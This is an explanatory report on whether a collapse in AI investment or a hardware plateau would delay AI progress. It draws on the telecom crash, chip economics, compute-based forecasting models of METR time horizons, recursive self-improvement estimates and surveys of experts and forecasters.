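By early December, shares in Oracle and CoreWeave had fallen 70 percent from their peaks and Nvidia's 38 percent, according to The Week. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that an index of Chinese technology shares had dropped about 40 percent by late October. Share prices reflect expectations about profits, interest rates, competition and regulation, so they cannot show whether AI is improving. For example, if rival laboratories matched each other's models and cut prices, customers would gain from better AI while shareholders lost money.

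Revenue is a slightly better guide, because people seldom pay more for something that has not become more useful. The Wall Street Journal blames OpenAI's flat sales largely on the weak reception of GPT-6.2. But users may have found the model disappointing, too expensive or no better than Anthropic's, and sales figures don't show which. High share prices are just as ambiguous. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that investors who expected AI to take over chip design would consider Nvidia worthless, so its high value implies that investors expect useful but not transformative AI. But even investors who expected AI to take over chip design could value Nvidia for the profits it could make before then.

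Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Milmo, in *‘We could hit a wall’*, that an unforeseen technical obstacle could cause a financial crash, because many investors expect steady progress. He considered this unlikely. An investment bust can also occur while the technology continues to improve, as happened in telecommunications.

### The telecom crash of 2000 to 2002

The US opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996, and companies rushed to lay optical fibre. WorldCom, one of the largest, spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing twelvefold each year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Engineers added to the surplus by learning to send 80 or more colours of light through a fibre that had carried one, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned for.

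American telecom companies' capital spending peaked at nearly $120 billion in 2000 and fell by about half by 2003. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after an accounting fraud. Equipment makers also suffered, partly because Lucent and Nortel had lent customers money to buy their products. Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, cut its research and development spending by more than half between 2001 and 2003. The industry's capital spending was still below its 2000 level in 2022.

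Internet traffic kept growing through the telecom crash. Most of the new fibre lay unused in 2002, and its new owners had paid very little for it. An Indian company paid $130 million for an undersea network on which Tyco had spent more than $2 billion. Cheap capacity helped Indian firms sell services to American customers, and online video spread in the years after YouTube opened in 2005. Although investors lost their money, later companies could use the cables already laid.

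### Why chips may leave less behind

Optical fibre lasts for decades, and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at either end. In an AI data centre, the building and power connection also last, but most of the money goes on equipment that soon becomes outdated. About 75 percent of Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

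If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 percent a year, new chips will offer about five times as much performance per dollar after four years. Companies disagree about how long their equipment stays useful. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. A shorter assumed life lowers reported profits in the early years, because spreading the expense of $100 billion in chips over three years adds $33 billion to annual expenses, compared with $18 billion over five and a half.

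An outdated chip can still be worth running. Electricity for an H100 costs about $600 a year, a small fraction of the chip's original price, so anyone who bought H100s cheaply from a bankrupt company could rent them out for very little. Researchers might then have more computing power than before the crash, but only for a few years. If investment recovered after a decade, the buildings and grid connections would still be useful, but almost none of the chips would be. More of the chips would still be useful if the crash coincided with a hardware plateau, because no better ones would have replaced them.

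### Shortages of memory, power and Taiwanese chips

A supply shock reduces the number of chips that developers can buy or run, even if investors are eager to pay. Rents for existing chips are the clearest way to tell it apart from a loss of confidence:

| Event | Rents for existing chips | New chips | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidence | Fall | Buyers cancel orders | Higher revenue, or write-offs of bad debt |
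| Memory shortage | Rise | Cost more and arrive late | New memory factories |
| Electricity shortage | Rise | Wait for power | New power stations and grid connections |
| War over Taiwan | Rise steeply | Mostly stop arriving | Peace, or new factories elsewhere |

Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all the memory that AI chips use. This high-speed memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so growing AI demand also raises prices for phones and personal computers. New factories take years to build. AI companies can outbid most other buyers in the meantime, so a shortage would probably make computing power more expensive without stopping its growth. A shortage can also make investment look healthier than it is. Microsoft expects its capital spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because memory and storage cost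 more.

Supply problems such as power shortages can lower spending figures, which could be mistaken for falling demand. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had forecast, and said the reason was that outside suppliers had delivered computing capacity late. Sterling describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity. At the recent rate of improvement, a chip that sits unused for a year loses about a third of its value relative to a new one, so long delays could cause funding problems by leaving borrowers unable to repay.

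*Slowing Moore's Law*, a 2012 essay by Gwern Branwen, examined the weak points of chip manufacturing in the context of brain emulation. Simulating a human brain on a computer would need far more computing power than existed, and further progress depended on advanced factories, which were few because they were extremely expensive. Branwen concluded that governments could slow computing by regulating or attacking these factories, but that terrorists would struggle to do so. Manufacturing has become more concentrated since then. The industry depends on TSMC and on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

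Ordinary disruptions have done little lasting harm to chip production. After Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years, in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment running again within ten hours. A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island could stop production there for years, since new factories would also need trained staff and specialised suppliers. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but far too few to replace its Taiwanese output. Chips already installed elsewhere would keep working, and their owners could prioritise AI research. Such a war would probably delay AI more than the loss of a few investors, but market data are little help in estimating its likelihood.

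### How today's funding differs from that of the earlier winters

Since the first AI winter, companies have replaced governments as the main funders of AI research, but a small number of people still make the funding decisions. Some of them can resist impatient shareholders, though they can't force lenders to renew loans. The founders of Meta and Alphabet control most of the votes in their companies. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

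AI spending is also far larger than it was in the 1980s. Companies spent over $1 billion on AI in 1985, or roughly $3 billion at 2026 prices. The four largest spenders now spend that much in less than two days. If those four halved their spending from the 2026 level, to about $365 billion a year, they would still be spending more than the roughly $250 billion they spent in 2024.

Total installed AI computing power would keep growing after such a fall. The amount added by new chips has grown 2.5-fold each year, so the installed total is about 1.67 times the latest year's purchases. If spending halved and stayed there while computing power per dollar rose by 49 percent a year, the next year's purchases would add 0.75 times as much computing power as the last year's. The total would grow by about 45 percent a year instead of 150 percent, before subtracting chips that wear out. If chips also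 stopped improving, it would grow by 30 percent in the first year and 23 percent in the second.

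## Forecasting models of how long a slowdown would delay AI

Estimating how many years slower growth in computing power would delay AI requires a rule that links computing power to what AI can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives one for the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Under this rule, if a laboratory's research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Research compute covers training runs and experiments, but not running finished models.

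METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the horizon. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then gives each AI the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

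### Why the horizon would slow in step with compute

The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*, so doubling the efficiency is worth as much as doubling the compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The other equation gives the speed at which researchers improve efficiency. They work faster with more compute for experiments, *E*, while the exponent β reflects how ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises:

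d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This rate falls when *A*^β grows faster than *E*^λ and rises when *A*^β grows more slowly, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. As long as compute grows as fast as it has, most of this adjustment takes months.

Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when *A* × *C* rises by 1 percent. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate *g*, then

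growth of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*.

Compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in this model only if γ was constant. If γ stays constant, halving *g* halves the horizon's growth rate. The paper uses estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so the horizon doubles about 0.89 times for each doubling of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend.

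The model leaves out researchers, on the assumption that a shortage of compute limits progress more than a shortage of people does. Adding them changes the result only slightly. If compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50. That case resembles a hardware plateau, in which laboratories can still hire. In an AI winter, hiring would slow too, so the model without researchers would fit better.

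### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models that use the same methods but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

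A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large models on the same text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. After an adjustment for this, the figure rose to 94.9 percent.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and the researchers do not consider it decisive. Other models with a constant γ would pass the same test. The data also fit slightly better if γ falls as compute grows. If it does fall, slowdowns cause much longer delays, because each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Under OpenAI's spending plan, the delay in reaching tasks that take a person a week then rises from two years to seven.

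The same method puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, close to earlier results. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the agreement only weakly supports the model.

### The forecast under OpenAI's 2025 spending plan

The researchers reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings. They took its spending up to 2030 from company projections reported in the press in September 2025, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. In this forecast, compute grows at roughly its past pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In 2033, AI would reach a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a person a month, rather than in 2029, as it would if the past trend continued. An 80 percent success rate on these tasks would be delayed by seven years.

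The delay is longer at 80 percent because models reach that level later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Any harder milestone would be delayed longer for the same reason. If transformative AI requires more than month-long tasks, a slowdown that starts in 2028 would delay it by more than four years.

OpenAI's spending plans have grown since then. The headline of the press report behind the forecast gave $350 billion in computing costs, while a later report put commitments at about $750 billion by the end of the decade. The two totals may not cover the same years or costs. A larger budget brings every milestone forward, but how fast the horizon grows depends on how fast the budget rises, not on its size. If OpenAI spent twice as much by 2028 and then held its spending constant, progress would reach a higher level but still slow sharply from there.

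The forecast also assumes that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so it describes a mild funding slowdown without a hardware plateau.

### What the rule implies for a plateau and a spending freeze

Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending for the other three quarters. If the growth in research compute divides the same way, each doubling of the horizon would take a third longer if chips stopped improving, and four times as long if spending stopped growing. The table's figures are calculated from the rule rather than taken from the paper. Ten doublings multiply the horizon by about a thousand.

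| Case | If the horizon now doubles every 7 months | Extra time for ten doublings | If it now doubles every 4 months | Extra time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stop improving, spending keeps its pace | 9.3 months | 1.9 years | 5.3 months | 1.1 years |
| Spending stops growing, chips keep improving | 28 months | 17.5 years | 16 months | 10 years |

The estimate for a plateau is too low if the plateau lasts. After two or three years, the leading laboratories would no longer be able to increase their share of the world's chips, and their compute would grow only about 1.7-fold a year. Each doubling of the horizon would then take three times as long as on trend.

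The estimated delay from a spending freeze is too high if the freeze ends. Progress would run at a quarter of its usual speed during a six-year freeze, so the delay would be at most four and a half years. The two past AI winters lasted about six and thirteen years by the usual dates.

### Horizons have grown faster than the rule predicts

The model depends on the horizon growing at a constant rate, but growth has sped up. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data up to April 2026, gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, which makes recent growth 46 percent faster than the long-run rate. Training compute did not accelerate to match, so something else must have contributed to the faster growth.

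One possible cause of the speed-up is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that more than two thirds of these models' improvement came from more time to think. Thinking time uses compute when the model runs, which Whitfill and colleagues do not count. Thinking time was able to rise quickly in 2024 and 2025 because it started from almost nothing, but there are not enough chips to keep multiplying it for everyday use. If this caused the speed-up, growth should return to its old rate and the rule would apply again from a higher starting point.

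In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR considered a similar possibility. Developers had begun to train models specifically for multi-step tasks, and the easiest gains from this training might run out. METR still thought faster growth was more likely. It expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, but thought extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

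Some of the acceleration in AI time horizons may come from how they are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models' horizons passed through the easy range in 2023 and 2024 but kept rising quickly afterwards, so Fithian's result cannot explain all of the acceleration.

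Measurements of the longest horizons are less reliable. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, equivalent to only about six weeks of progress at the recent pace (METR 2026). METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used until the autumn.

In November METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

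Naam's figures from inside OpenAI also suggest slower progress on real work. The length of research tasks that AI could complete there with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The figures cover only four months at one company, but if Naam is right, the four-month doubling time in the table is too short for the kind of work that matters most, and the same percentage slowdown would cause a longer delay.

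### Whether AI research could accelerate without more hardware

Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software-only acceleration by assumption. If AI can replace researchers and improve algorithms quickly without many more experiments, their forecast stops applying. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this effect must be. They call the result a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even though the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

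return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast the inputs to research grow. Both roughly triple each year, so the researchers set the return to 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that making algorithms 1 percent more efficient adds about 0.065 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

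To estimate how close AI was to this threshold, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The earlier model's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well below 15 percent. The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but that the effect of each point is probably rising.

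Self-reported productivity has risen a good deal since then. In October 2026, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, double their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, a doubling would pass the 15 percent threshold if the new model scored less than about five points higher. But Infobae reports that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

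Cunningham and colleagues collect other measures that the laboratories have published of how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures show heavy use of AI, but code is only one part of research, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's systems cannot yet design their own successors.

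METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) is harder to dismiss, because outsiders examined the data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers cannot check it.

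If METR is right, compute and capability no longer grow in fixed proportion, at least for now. But below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, help from AI multiplies the effect of other inputs, and long-run progress still depends on how fast those inputs grow. Slower compute growth would then slow algorithmic progress too, much as in the Whitfill model.

A simplified calculation shows how much the strength of the feedback matters. Suppose a winter and a plateau together stop all growth in compute and staff. Without AI help, constant research effort raises efficiency by the same absolute amount each year, and the next doubling takes eight months. The strength of the feedback is the product in the condition above, so Cunningham and colleagues' estimate corresponds to about 0.6.

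| Strength of the feedback | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for efficiency to rise 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 2 times | 21 years |
| 0.6 | 1.3 times | 6.3 years |
| 1 | Unchanged | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 2.6 years |

The calculation treats the strength as constant, but it could fall after a period of fast growth. AI might improve only some of the algorithms that training needs, and the others would then limit the total gain, as the sequential part of a task limits the total speedup under Amdahl's law.

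The most serious problem during a plateau is that many algorithmic improvements may work only at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would not help until the developer had more compute, so even fully automated research would stall on a fixed stock of chips. Experiments could also become the bottleneck, since a thousand AI researchers with only enough compute for ten would mostly wait for results. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding agents increases repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

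Two of the paper's authors are less sceptical than its calibration might suggest. They call the calibration a loose first draft in a note published by METR (2026), where they also say that they do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Evidence from 2026 supports a real speed-up in AI research, but nobody has observed one while compute was flat, as it would be in a hardware plateau.

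### The AI Futures model and Cotra's earlier forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a model in which AI progress can accelerate through software improvements alone. The model uses time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to do all of a laboratory's coding. Coding and experiments together improve algorithms, and a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve. AI also gradually takes over research judgements, such as which experiments to run. Progress accelerates if AI's judgement improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and levels off otherwise.

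In this model, a slowdown that begins before AI has automated coding delays automation and everything that follows. One that begins after AI has taken over most research may matter much less, because software progress can continue. METR's November results suggest that judgement remains AI's weak point, which makes it less likely that AI will take over most research soon.

The model's dates are sensitive to a few assumptions. According to 80,000 Hours, the group's first version neglected how improvements get harder to find, and correcting this was part of an update that moved the group's forecasts back by one to two years. A METR researcher has published a simplified version, which makes it easier to see which assumptions affect the result most (METR, 2026).

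Before time horizons existed, the best-known forecast of this kind was *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model by comparison with biology. Her lowest estimate was based on the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and her highest on all the computation nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹. She then projected when a developer could afford each amount. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

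Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of about 1 percent of national income. Under these assumptions, the compute used in the largest training run grows about 1.9-fold a year after 2025, compared with fivefold a year recently. Including better algorithms, growth is about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly 15-fold recently.

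By present standards, Cotra's central forecast already described a slowdown. The comparison shows that forecasters can underestimate investment, and that a return to slower growth could delay transformative AI by decades if the compute requirement is high. But that requirement is a guess that spans 17 orders of magnitude. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra now works at METR and thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

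### Why AI might come soon or much later

80,000 Hours calls 2028 to 2032 a make-or-break period for AGI. AI has grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses. At current rates, it will use a very large share of all three by 2032, so its inputs can then grow only as fast as the world produces more of them. The next training run might also cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion, which investors would pay only if AI had begun to replace human labour on a large scale. If AGI had not arrived by 2032, progress would continue but would depend on building chip factories and improving chips.

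The Whitfill rule shows why this would split forecasts into early and late dates. Suppose that the time horizon doubles every four months from January 2027, that spending stops growing in January 2030, and that each doubling then takes 16 months. Nobody knows how many doublings transformative AI would require, so the example tries several:

| Doublings needed from January 2027 | Arrival on trend | Arrival with the slowdown | Delay |
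|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | September 2029 | September 2029 | None |
| 12 | January 2031 | January 2034 | 3 years |
| 15 | January 2032 | January 2038 | 6 years |
| 20 | September 2033 | September 2044 | 11 years |

If transformative AI needed between 8 and 20 doublings, its possible arrival dates would span four years on trend but fifteen years with the slowdown. The chance of arrival in any one year would fall sharply after 2030. The possibility of a software-only acceleration would widen the range further, because it would bring the early dates forward, while the late dates would still apply if the acceleration never began.

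Assuming that transformative AI arrives after a fixed number of doublings is a simplification. METR's original paper points out that an AI able to do anything a person can would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. So either a finite horizon is enough to transform the economy, or transformative AI requires the trend to steepen. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, so AI could reach a very long measured horizon before it could do most jobs.

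The date of the slowdown is also uncertain. Revenue could grow enough to pay for expansion beyond 2032, or disappointed investors could end the expansion much sooner. Developers may find another way to turn compute into capability, as they did when they began training models to reason as well as to predict text. 80,000 Hours treats this as the main unknown.

A winter that started earlier would affect all the dates in the table, including the first. If spending stopped growing in January 2028 and never recovered, eight doublings would take until September 2034, five years later than on trend. If spending growth returned to its old rate after three years, the doublings would take until December 2031, a delay of two and a quarter years. Unused computing power or a backlog of untested ideas could shorten that delay, but the rule accounts for neither.

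## What surveyed experts and forecasters say about slowdowns

The forecasting models assume that AI progress depends on computing power in a particular way. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, has asked them what progress depends on. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report on the third survey, from October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, replied. The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. It had 1,580 usable responses and a response rate of 10 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

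### How much slower with half of each input

The 2023 survey asked respondents how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade if one of five inputs had been halved: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI most, and less researcher effort or algorithmic progress least. But their answers for the five inputs were fairly close, and they thought each had contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues see this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress.

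The question cut some inputs more deeply than others. For computation, it halved the fall in costs on a logarithmic scale. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it rises 16-fold in a decade, but in the imagined decade it would have risen only fourfold. Researchers would have ended up with a quarter of the computing power per dollar, whereas the funding scenario left them with half the funding. Computation came first by only a small margin despite this deeper cut, which supports the researchers' reading.

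It is less clear whether respondents agree with Whitfill and colleagues' rule that progress slows in proportion to the growth of compute. Under that rule, if compute grows fourfold a year, a laboratory that always had half as much would be only about six months behind, because its compute would double in that time. If its compute had instead grown at half the rate, it would be five years behind after ten years. Respondents who thought half the funding would have slowed AI substantially either disagree with the rule or took the question to be about a lower growth rate.

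Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, since surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have prevented all progress. Portfolio's account of the 2024 survey gives no results for this question, so the best available answers date from before most of the current spending boom.

### Which pace researchers prefer

AI Impacts also asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." In 2023, 675 people answered, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2024 survey repeated the question:

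| Preferred pace | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 34.7% | 34% |
| of which much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Faster | 38.4% | 34% |

Researchers were about evenly divided both times. The lead of "faster" over "slower" in 2023 is within the margin of error for a sample of that size. The question is more relevant to a winter or a plateau than to a pause at one company, because the instruction about all projects means that nobody falls behind a rival. But respondents weren't told why AI would slow down. Someone who wants slower progress might still not want a winter that also cuts funding for safety research.

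Some researchers who believe AI is dangerous do not want it to slow down. In the 2024 survey, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, while only 34 percent preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress also gave those odds, about a sixth of researchers would see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster without wanting a slower pace.

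Opinion may have shifted since then, but the newer polls are weak evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and almost 40 percent wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. With so few respondents, the margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points either way. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development. This may be the same poll, with the researchers who wanted to stop added to those who wanted to slow down.

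### How the wording moves the dates

AI Impacts asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a stricter standard than transformative AI. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave it a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

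The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50 percent, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The others gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their combined answers put the 50 percent date 34 years away. This 17-year gap is longer than most of the delays that the forecasting models predict, so these surveys could not detect such a delay even if respondents expected one.

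The question about machine intelligence includes an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption." A similar question, about when machines could take over every occupation, has no such instruction, and in 2023 its 50 percent date was 2116, about 70 years later than the date for machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues mention expected disruption as one possible reason for the gap, but they also mention others, such as that respondents to the occupation question first had to think about particular jobs, so the gap can't be read as an estimate of how long a winter would last.

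### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that survey, AGI means a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

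The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. The experts' 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20 percent chance that it does not moves the date for even odds to the late 2050s, according to a rough calculation from the published medians.

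The panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The Institute at first presented such answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why they are not. An expert who was certain that AI would end up between slow and moderate progress might expect 28 percent of the panel to choose "slow" without seeing a 28 percent chance of slow progress. The Institute changed its wording after the criticism. Even the slow description assumed that AI would keep improving, so none of the options resembled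 an AI winter.

The 2026 survey's question about AI's importance in 2040 is a better guide to slow progress. It uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Experts on average gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. That leaves a 30 percent chance of level 7 or below, which would mean AI matters no more in 2040 than credit cards do. This could happen because funding collapses, but also because AI improves steadily yet proves less useful than people hope, or because companies are slow to adopt it.

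Averages like these hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first three surveys and found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Questions about a winter on forecasting platforms

Few forecasting questions concern a funding collapse, and those attract few forecasters. Anthony (2018) asked Metaculus users, in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, to predict the value at the end of 2021 of an index created for the question. The 79 forecasters settled on −0.632, and the actual value was −0.5. One resolved question is not enough to judge how well such forecasters would anticipate an AI winter.

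Several other questions are less relevant than they sound. *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat*, a play-money betting question, stood at 18 percent in October 2025, with about 50 traders. It is about whether people will cause an AI winter on purpose before 2030, which would be a deliberate pause. In September 2024, a list of questions beside *Which of the following AI pundits will publicly recant the belief* showed a 65 percent chance that at least one of several named researchers would claim before 2030 that an AI winter was under way, but a researcher could make that claim while investment was still rising.

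*The prospect of an AI winter*, an online essay, gives a 5 percent chance that annual global AI investment will fall by at least half by 2030. This is one person's estimate, and the author claims little robustness for it.

Few people have forecast continued growth in AI revenue, either. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 70 percent chance that the top two AI laboratories would together have annualised revenue above $1 trillion in 2030, but only nine people had answered. OpenAI and Anthropic had about $118 billion between them in late 2026, so they would have to grow by about 70 percent a year for four years to reach $1 trillion. Forecasting platforms have far more forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone. About 1,700 people had forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system would appear, with a median of June 2028.

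### How well the panels have done

Experts have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it in recent years. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. For example, experts in the 2026 survey forecast that the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

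Another group of forecasters did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes these forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their success on benchmarks slightly favours short timelines, though a good forecast for one year is weak evidence about the next ten. The revenue error is more relevant to the chance of an AI winter, because even people who expected fast progress underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

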